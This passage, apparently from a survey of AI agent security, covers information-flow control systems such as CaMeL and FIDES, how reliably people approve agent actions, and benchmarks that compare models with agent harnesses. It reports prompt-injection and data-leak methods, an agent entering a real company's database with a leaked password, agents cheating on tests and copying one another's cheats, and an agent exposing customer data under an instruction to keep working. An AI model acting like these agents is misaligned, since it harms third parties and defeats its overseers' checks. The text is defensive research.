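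The choice of model also mattered. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. This is not a controlled comparison, because the exercise had two versions and some runs were set up wrongly. Without internet access, none of the models could have taken those actions.

In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four other incidents, which involved seven runs. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with it. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were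 real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. The model was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

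Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as planned, would have prevented all four incidents. It also argues that models should behave well when other protections fail, and judged that these models did not. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Better training therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it, as correctly configured isolation would have. A firm has good reason to want both, although an agent that pays invoices is much less likely to attack anyone than models doing hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, as these were.

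### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even a well-enforced limit can allow harm if it checks only one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a check of that request alone would miss the earlier step that put the full details in the file.

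Their remedy is a monitor that records which files each new file drew on, then compares the combined result with the user's instruction. If part of that history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of "allowed". In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, letting the monitor block actions cut the share of attacks that ended in a forbidden result from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent completed slightly less harmless work. Catching the invoice firm's split €9,000 payment requires the same kind of record, since no single instalment breaks the rule.

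*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents did more than people had asked even while staying within their permissions. After a refusal, they also tended to look for another way to proceed, so blocking one action may only change which permitted action the agent tries next.

### Who writes the rules

Most work is less structured than a bank transfer, which has a few fields and is already covered by a firm's rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the task. One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"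 for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for those who decided every action and 53.9% for those with automated review. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved 67% of the unauthorized actions, while the people who decided every action approved 40%. They may have assumed that the system had already screened these requests, but the study cannot confirm this. Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because the researcher put all the later recruits in the group that wrote rules.

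A firm's security staff would probably write stricter rules than these participants did, but they would still have to connect each rule to the right tools. The same study used a model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions, and in a simulation a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

### Who approves the exceptions

When a policy returns "ask", safety depends on the person who answers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the action's exact details, the user's original instruction and a full history reduced this to 32.5%. A display that also stated the combined consequence reduced it to 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance. The typical decision took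 33 seconds with this last display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

Those volunteers made 12 decisions each, but people who face hundreds of prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the company thinks users can start approving prompts out of habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

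Anthropic has a model review most actions in place of the user. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, the company's tests found that this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the actions that went too far. Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. It also has the same weaknesses as any other reviewer agent. A sandbox does not depend on a reviewer's judgment, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone has to reconfigure it for each new capability.

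The invoice firm can protect its approvers' attention by asking them to approve fewer payments. At 33 seconds each, 200 payments would take a person almost two hours. If the bank tool settled 190 of them from the firm's records, the other ten would take under six minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it, and that people rotate between tasks to limit fatigue. The first rule would stop the employee with the shell company from approving that company's invoice, but only if somebody at the firm knew who owned the company.

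## How tracking information flow protects a system, and where it stops

A permission check on the bank tool examines the contents of a payment request but has no record of where they came from, so it treats an account number from a stranger's email the same as one from the firm's supplier list. Information-flow control, a technique from computer security, supplies that record. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the system uses the data, and checks them before each action.

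### Labels for trust and secrecy

Dorothy Denning set out the general form of the technique in 1976. Each value has a security class, and the order of the classes determines where information may flow. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep running across many requests, traces the two usual kinds of label to other early models. Bell and LaPadula's model keeps secret data from people who aren't allowed to read it, and Biba's keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs.

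In the simplest version, a value is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. When a system derives a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new value takes the stricter label of the two:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers, and combining two such labels gives a stricter one that contains only the readers on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A language model's output normally takes the strictest label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped the output.

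Before each action, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. One common policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision and supplied the inputs. Another allows a system to send data only if every recipient may read it. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, notes that a developer can require that sending data satisfy just one of these policies. A user can then deliberately send a secret to an outsider, but planted text cannot cause the system to do so.

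At the invoice firm, the account number in a supplier's email is untrusted, and so is the copy in the reader's record. The system may show the number to an employee, but the bank tool rejects any payment that uses it because the payee field accepts only trusted values. To make a payment, the firm takes the supplier from its own order record, the account number from its supplier list and the amount from the manager's approval.

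The label check is stricter than checking that an account appears somewhere on the list. A dishonest supplier on the list could put its own account number in another supplier's invoice, and the number would pass the list check. The label check would still reject the number because it came from an email.

### Non-interference

The property that labels are meant to secure is called non-interference. For trust, it means that untrusted inputs have no effect on trusted outputs. Let $t$ be a system's trusted inputs, $u$ its untrusted inputs and $F_T(t,u)$ its trusted outputs. Then

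$$F_T(t,u) = F_T(t,u') \quad \text{for all } t, u, u'.$$

Replacing the supplier's email with any other text would not change the payments the firm makes, although it could change the text on the employee's screen. The secrecy version of this property likewise requires public outputs to stay the same whatever the secret inputs are. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so for them the probabilities of the outputs must stay the same.

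Full non-interference is too strict for much useful work. If the firm pays an invoice only after the email has arrived, an untrusted event affects whether a payment happens. Designers therefore allow controlled exceptions, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls endorsement and declassification. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, a manager who approves an invoice for €4,200 in effect endorses the amount. Declassification releases selected secret data.

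### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which adds labels to the dual-model pattern, where only a model without tools reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, summarizes the design. At the invoice firm, the design would work as follows.

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the email, extracts the details, looks up the approval and makes one payment.
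2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each tool result with its source and permitted readers.
3. When the program needs a detail from the email, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer with the email's tags.
4. The interpreter records which earlier values each new value depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tags. The policy for payments refuses an account number that came from an email.

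Planted text cannot add a payment, as in the dual-model pattern. The last step also stops a false account number, which the dual-model pattern alone would let through.

### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a planner chooses each action after seeing the last result.

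1. The planner starts with a trusted context, which contains the user's request.
2. A tool returns data with a label on each field. If a field would make the context's label stricter, the software hides it and gives the planner only a variable name.
3. The planner can pass the hidden value to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.
4. The planner can also open the variable and read it. Its context then becomes untrusted, and so does every action it chooses afterwards.
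5. The software checks the labels before each tool call and blocks any call that breaks the policy.

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every step in its program. FIDES's planner can revise its plan after reading something, but it then loses access to some actions. It can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and a developer can let that answer influence a consequential action. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a planted instruction, but an attacker may still be able to make it wrong.

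### The first results

Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, with planted instructions in some of the data. With GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. (AgentDojo's own scoring counts three, which the researchers reclassified after reading the runs.)

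The basic agent also allowed no attacks once it had labels and policy checks, so the checks stopped the attacks. Hiding data in variables helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks. In the Slack tasks, the basic agent completed 93.3% of harmless tasks without checks. With checks, it completed 20.0% and FIDES completed 47.6%.

The perfect security score depends on how the researchers set the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo targeted it, but a firm would not know which fields its attackers would target. The result is good evidence that software can enforce correct labels, but it does not show that people would set them correctly.

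*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said. In the other, the benchmark counted quoting a planted hotel review as an attack.

### What the checks cost

Later experiments confirm that enforcement substantially reduces performance on these tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. They also report a Slack result for TypeGuard, the software from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026). TypeGuard lets a sub-agent use tools freely until it reads untrusted data. The table also includes the 2025 figures for FIDES.

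| System and model | Tasks | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Slack | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |

There are only 16 banking tasks and 21 Slack tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The losses occur because many of the tasks require an agent to act on something it reads, such as a bill in a file, which a strict policy forbids.

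*Kairos* (2026) compared CaMeL with Progent, which limits permissions without tracking data flow, on all four sets of tasks. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against CaMeL and 5.4% against Progent, but CaMeL completed only 40.4% of harmless tasks, while Progent completed 82.1%. A bank might accept that trade-off for payments, but few firms would for all their office work.

Garby and colleagues recovered some of the lost work through endorsement, which lets the agent's model mark chosen data as trusted, but only while it writes the plan, before it reads anything from outside. With GPT-5.2 and full enforcement, the agent completed 75.0% of the banking tasks. Without endorsement, completion fell by 10 to 13 percentage points on the two models they tested that way. Across three models, the agent failed to resist the attack in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to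 follow a file's payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

Tracking information flow can also reduce how often a person has to approve an agent's actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that deployed agents such as GitHub Copilot already ask for confirmation before consequential actions. They counted how many approvals each design would need over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked every time needed 48.2 approvals on average. Labels reduced this to 32.4, because the agent asked only when a check failed, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8.

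The paper's own agent, Prudentia, gives its planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. It finished 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. The approvals were simulated, assuming that a person would accept every legitimate request and stop every attack. Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a whole email. One endorsement can replace ten approvals for a list of ten jobs, but if the person endorses a malicious email, all ten actions go ahead.

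Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way because they usually look at the screen to decide what to do next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design by having the planner write a program with branches for what the screen might show. With larger commercial models, the adapted design kept up to 57% of the original performance.

### What the guarantee assumes

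CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy, and that an attacker controls only outside data. They also need correct labels, suitable policies and software that tracks every relevant flow. If these conditions hold, planted text cannot cause an action that the policy forbids, no matter how persuasive the text is or how many times an attacker tries. For the invoice firm, that would be a much stronger assurance than a low attack success rate.

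FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which means it tracks data that moves directly from one place to another but not what someone can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent sends a reminder only to customers with low balances, anyone who sees a reminder learns something about that customer's balance. Costa and colleagues judged that preventing such leaks would make the system too restrictive.

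CaMeL also tries to track choices, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never labels the variable secret, although its value now reveals that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL restarts failed programs from code outside its tracking. An attacker could use repeated failures to extract a secret one bit at a time. Their own system has a computer-checked proof that it satisfies a form of non-interference, except where a plan uses endorsement. The property proved still allows secret or untrusted data to affect whether a program finishes.

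An attacker can also use planted data to choose which of a planner's prewritten steps run. If a program pays urgent invoices immediately and schedules the rest, an attacker can mark an invoice urgent to have it paid immediately. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering and found that some of it remained possible even with additional defenses.

None of these systems addresses misuse, because they trust the user. The shell company's invoice would still get paid, since its approval and account number both come from trusted records.

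Labels also do not show whether the content of a permitted field is true. The firm may allow untrusted text in a summary for the employee, and a planted instruction could make the quarantined model omit an invoice from that summary. Even displaying untrusted text carries some risk, because an employee could read the attacker's account number on the screen and type it into the supplier list. The software would then label the number trusted because it came from staff.

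Someone also has to set the labels, often by guessing. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's permitted readers were its sender and recipients, although people may have shared it more widely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how text from several sources forms one continuous stream in the model's context, without clear boundaries for labels.

Labels can also disappear when a model rewrites or stores text. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tracker that also looks for reworded text, influence on decisions and information kept in memory. It traced flows much better than FIDES did in 400 scenarios drawn from 20 agent frameworks. But it works on records of completed runs, so it can help a firm investigate a bad payment, not block one.

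### When untrusted data becomes a request

A multi-agent system can lose labels at every hand-off. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. Neither that agent nor the orchestrator obeyed it, but the orchestrator put the database text into its message to a third agent, which treated the message as a request from its user. The third agent then wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data.

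The researchers call this boundary laundering. They proved it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents can pass on what tools return. The invoice firm would have this problem if its planner copied the reader's record into a request to the payment agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. One part contains instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other contains data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planner. The sending agent's planner could then write "pay the invoice in the attached record" without exposing the payment agent's planner to the record's text.

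The experiment tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. Running CaMeL separately in each agent reduced this to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate CaMeL setup involved boundary laundering. The difference between 0.2% and zero probably understates the danger, because these attacks came from a single-agent benchmark and most did not need to cross between agents.

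On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The losses for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies on data, so the results do not reflect the checks that nearly halved CaMeL's completion rate in banking. The design covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, not those that share a memory or message one another freely.

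### Private data in internal messages

Developers who check only a system's final outputs can miss leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) measured private data in final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory, using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leakage rate in final outputs was lower for multi-agent systems (27.2%) than for single agents (43.2%). But the multi-agent rate rose to 68.9% when internal messages and memory were also counted.

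An internal message does not always harm anyone. If the invoice firm's reader sends a supplier's phone number to the planner, the number may never leave the firm. But anyone who can read the logs or take control of the planner can then see it, and a later agent may pass it on. The 68.9% measures exposure, and the harm depends on who can access those channels.

*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) studied systems in which an orchestrator directs other agents, one of which can query a database. Planted text in public data could lead that agent to fetch private records despite the database's access controls. According to the paper, a low success rate can be misleading. If each of 100 employees makes one request a day and one request in 500 causes a leak, the firm has about a 63% chance of at least one leak within five days.

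Peters-Gill and colleagues reproduced this setup with CaMeL in every agent and saw no leak, though they ran only five trials. The attack required the planted text to change the database agent's own plan, which CaMeL prevents.

Labels can protect internal channels if the software checks each message before delivery, not only the final output. *SafeFlow* (2026) applies labels this way across a whole multi-agent workflow. For example, it labels sensitive data and credentials, and it has a separate rule for untrusted content that reaches a planner.

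Secrecy labels are hard to contain because an agent that remembers a secret has to treat all its later work as secret, and so does any agent that uses that work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They measured the share of tool calls that a secret label affected, since a policy might block those calls. With five working agents and a task of 20 calls, 4 of them sensitive, labels affected about 5 percentage points more calls in a star layout than with direct communication between the agents. The orchestrator at the center of the star has to relay data between the other agents, so it picks up labels from all of them.

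Letting every agent talk directly to every other avoided that drawback, but the number of links to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No layout eliminated the losses, because some tasks need secret data to continue. The invoice firm could reduce the spread by sending account numbers directly from its records to the bank tool, so its planner never holds them.

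### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another without passing on a planted instruction or a secret. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

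Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Most used GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent total includes every session that submitted work and counts agents again in each new round. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

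How much the cheating rate rose depended on the model and the instructions. In one experiment, seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1's rate rose even more, from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this resistance can't be assumed of every Claude model.

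Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented later agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated (34%). When cheats had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test, which may be why some agents copied it.

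Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors without any mark of acceptance, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison groups agents by what their neighbors happened to do, so the smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, are better evidence that seeing cheating causes it. The spread also depended on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

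A fresh context reduced the effect of seeing an accepted cheat on later work. Among agents that moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

Labels for trust and secrecy would not normally stop any of this. The code in the record came from the team's own agents, everyone on the team could read it, and submitting code was their job. The mark "accepted" was accurate, because the code had passed the check. A developer could label all teammates' code untrusted and forbid it from influencing submissions. That would stop agents from copying cheats, but also from building on one another's honest work, which is usually why a developer gives them a shared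 record.

Blocking the record would not remove the whole problem either. Vaid told some agents working alone, in one sentence, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. They had seen no teammate's work, and the sentence came from the developer, whose instructions these systems trust. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, argues that unsafe behavior can arise from influence as well as content. A tracker could record that an agent had read a cheat before writing its own, but the trace would look the same if the agent had learned a legitimate technique.

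To change what agents learn about acceptable work, Vaid proposes marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and having honest agents warn the team before code is accepted. The timing matters because 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no mark.

At the invoice firm, several payment agents might share a log of completed payments. If the bank tool lets one agent split the €9,000 invoice into smaller payments, the other agents could learn from the log how to avoid asking a director, even though every entry would be true and correctly labeled. A running total for each invoice would block the first agent's split and any later attempts to copy it.

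## What experiments find when the model or the pipeline is swapped

The invoice firm could find out which improvement to buy by running several models in several pipelines and comparing the results. Between June and November 2026, researchers published such comparisons, mostly of coding agents. Some researchers concluded that the model determines how safe a system is, some that the pipeline does, and some that nobody can judge one without the other. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do, because they changed different things and looked for different failures.

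### Fifty-one configurations

Feng and colleagues ran the largest comparison, V3AST-Bench, in October 2026. They gave 212 risky coding tasks to 11 models in five harnesses and tested 51 of the 55 combinations. They left out GPT models in Claude Code and Claude models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In those pairings, the harness discards part of the model's reasoning record between steps, so the model would have to continue without it.

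Ordinary software decided whether harm had occurred by checking files, databases and the logs of services the agent contacted. In one task, a user asks the agent to merge a code change even though a required check has failed, and the agent has no permission to change the check. Merging anyway counts as harm. In the harmless version of the task, the check passes and the agent should merge.

Each configuration attempted every task and every twin four times. A task counted only if all four attempts at its twin succeeded, and it counted as harmful if any of the four risky runs caused harm. Under this strict rule, the harm rate pooled over all configurations is 55.0%, compared with 46.0% for a single run. The table shows the rate for each configuration, and the last column gives the difference between each model's best and worst harness.

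| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.4% | 73.2% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 75.8% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.8% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 46.9% | 44.7% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% | 14.6 |
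| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 70.4% | – | 66.5% | 64.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | – | 56.5% | 57.4% | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | – | 52.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | – | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 7.1 |

The median range across harnesses is 8.7 points. Within a single harness, the safest and least safe models are 66 to 78 points apart. This roughly eightfold difference exaggerates how much more the choice of model matters than the choice of harness.

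One reason is that the models include Qwen3.5-4B, which is far smaller than the models a firm would normally use for this work. Feng and colleagues also used it to calibrate the tasks, revising most of them until it caused harm, so its high harm rate is partly a result of the test's design. Without Qwen3.5-4B, the gap between models in the same harness is 57 to 73 points.

The other reason is that the range of 11 numbers tends to be wider than the range of five, even if they vary for the same reasons. A fairer measure is the average difference between two options:

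$$\bar d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}|r_i-r_j|,$$

where $r_i$ is the harm rate of configuration $i$ and $P$ is the set of pairs to compare. Two harnesses running the same model differ by 6.5 points on average, and two models in the same harness differ by 28.3. Leaving out both Qwen3.5 models, the averages are 7.0 and 21.5. The model therefore matters three or four times as much as the harness in this experiment.

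Competence does not explain the differences in harm between models. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of the twins in Codex, but Sol's rate of harm was 39 percentage points higher. Most models also did worse when the danger came from material they found while working than when the user asked for something harmful.

### When a model sees the risk and carries on

GLM-5.3 is the exception to the general pattern. It caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and on 77.0% in Codex, even though it completed 96.2% of the twins in both. GPT-5.5 was 40 points less safe than GLM-5.3 in Mini-SWE-agent but almost 7 points safer in Codex. A firm that picked GLM-5.3 for its results in Mini-SWE-agent could get one of the least safe systems in the table by running it in Codex.

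Feng and colleagues describe one way a harness can make a model less safe, though they do not isolate the cause. Codex instructs the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi do not. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to finish some code and make customer-support files downloadable without a login. The model recognized that this would expose customers' data to anyone with the link, and it considered pausing. But it reasoned that, with approvals switched off and an instruction to work autonomously, "stopping to ask for confirmation isn't really an option", and it published the change. In another run with the same instructions, Kimi K3 concluded that working autonomously did not mean giving up its judgment about safety, and it stopped.

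If instructions like this were a common cause of harm, models should do worse in Codex than in Pi. Eight of the nine models that ran in both did, seven of them by at most 7.2 points and GLM-5.3 by almost 50. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, including how much reasoning they request from some models, so the instruction may explain only part of even the smaller gaps. It probably does not explain GLM-5.3's gap by itself. Zhang and colleagues' overreach benchmark also had its highest rate with GLM-5.3 in OpenAI's harness, so the GLM-5.3 result is less likely to be a fluke.

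Feng and colleagues switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and the approvals and sandbox in Codex, which matters when using their results to judge pipelines. The runs took place in disposable containers, so they could not harm anyone outside, but nothing stopped an agent from damaging the project inside. One agent suspected that a program supplied with its task was malicious and tested it on copied files in a temporary folder, which the agent called a sandbox. The program could still write to the real project and left ten junk files there. An actual sandbox would have prevented this whether or not the model understood the sandbox's limits.

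### Malicious code in a project

*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for the importance of model choice. It studies software projects containing hidden malicious code that runs when an agent carries out an ordinary task. The researchers took 384 such projects, each of which had already succeeded against one configuration, and tested them on others, using four harnesses and 12 models in all.

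Changing the model within a harness moved the average attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points. Changing the harness around a model moved it by at most 9.1 points for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 7.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and by less than 3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 was the safest of these four models in every harness, with attack success rates of 27.6% to 29.4%. Yang and colleagues advise developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing a harness for its tools.

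That advice needs some care, because a more capable version of a model was not always safer. In DeepSeek's own harness, the attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time against V4-Pro and 53.6% against the smaller V4-Flash.

A more serious limit is that these figures come from reused attacks. When Yang and colleagues built attacks for each target, the attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 73% to 75% against the other three default configurations. Opus's large advantage against reused attacks shrank to about ten points. The default configurations differ in both model and harness, so the model alone may not explain the remaining difference, but the result fits what Nasr and colleagues found about attackers who adapt.

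Yang and colleagues also advise companies to invest in the model rather than in harness-side guardrails alone. Their experiment gives little support for this advice, because they compared whole harnesses rather than the same harness with and without a guardrail.

### The same model, four times less safe

GLM-5.2's results hardly changed between harnesses in the Trojan Horse tests, but in HarnessRisk, Bai and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against it more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It completed nearly as many of its tasks in Nanobot (92.9%) as in OpenClaw (95.3%). Attacks also succeeded less often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Nanobot, but it completed only 80.0% of its tasks there, compared with 94.5% in OpenClaw, so it may have avoided some attacks by getting less done.

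Even in these results, the model has a larger effect than the harness. Among the four models tested in all three harnesses, switching models within the same harness changes the result by 26.8 points on average, compared with 18.7 points for switching harnesses with the same model. The harness's effect is much closer to the model's here than in V3AST-Bench.

Bai and colleagues also recorded whether the agent pointed out a concrete security risk. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 did so in 92.2% of runs. Attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so at least 46.9% of runs included both a warning and a successful attack. In Nanobot, it pointed out a risk only slightly more often, in 99.7% of runs, yet far fewer attacks succeeded. So changing the harness must have mainly affected what GLM-5.2 did about a risk, much as in the Kimi K3 example. This doesn't hold generally, because in Hermes the same model pointed out risks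 less often than in OpenClaw and was still safer.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports the most extreme reversals. Bagmar and Saraf asked coding agents to set up software projects whose documents directed them to install something unsafe. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. The study covers nine configurations, but only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in more than one harness. The table shows these two models' pass rates on three of the attacks.

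| Attack | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted source at a local address | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Untrusted source at a web address | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Settings that redirect the installer | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With Sonnet, Copilot CLI was completely reliable at detecting the web address and useless at detecting the redirected settings, while Claude Code was the reverse, so neither harness is safer in general. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that detection depends on the combination of model and harness, and the results in this small table support that well.

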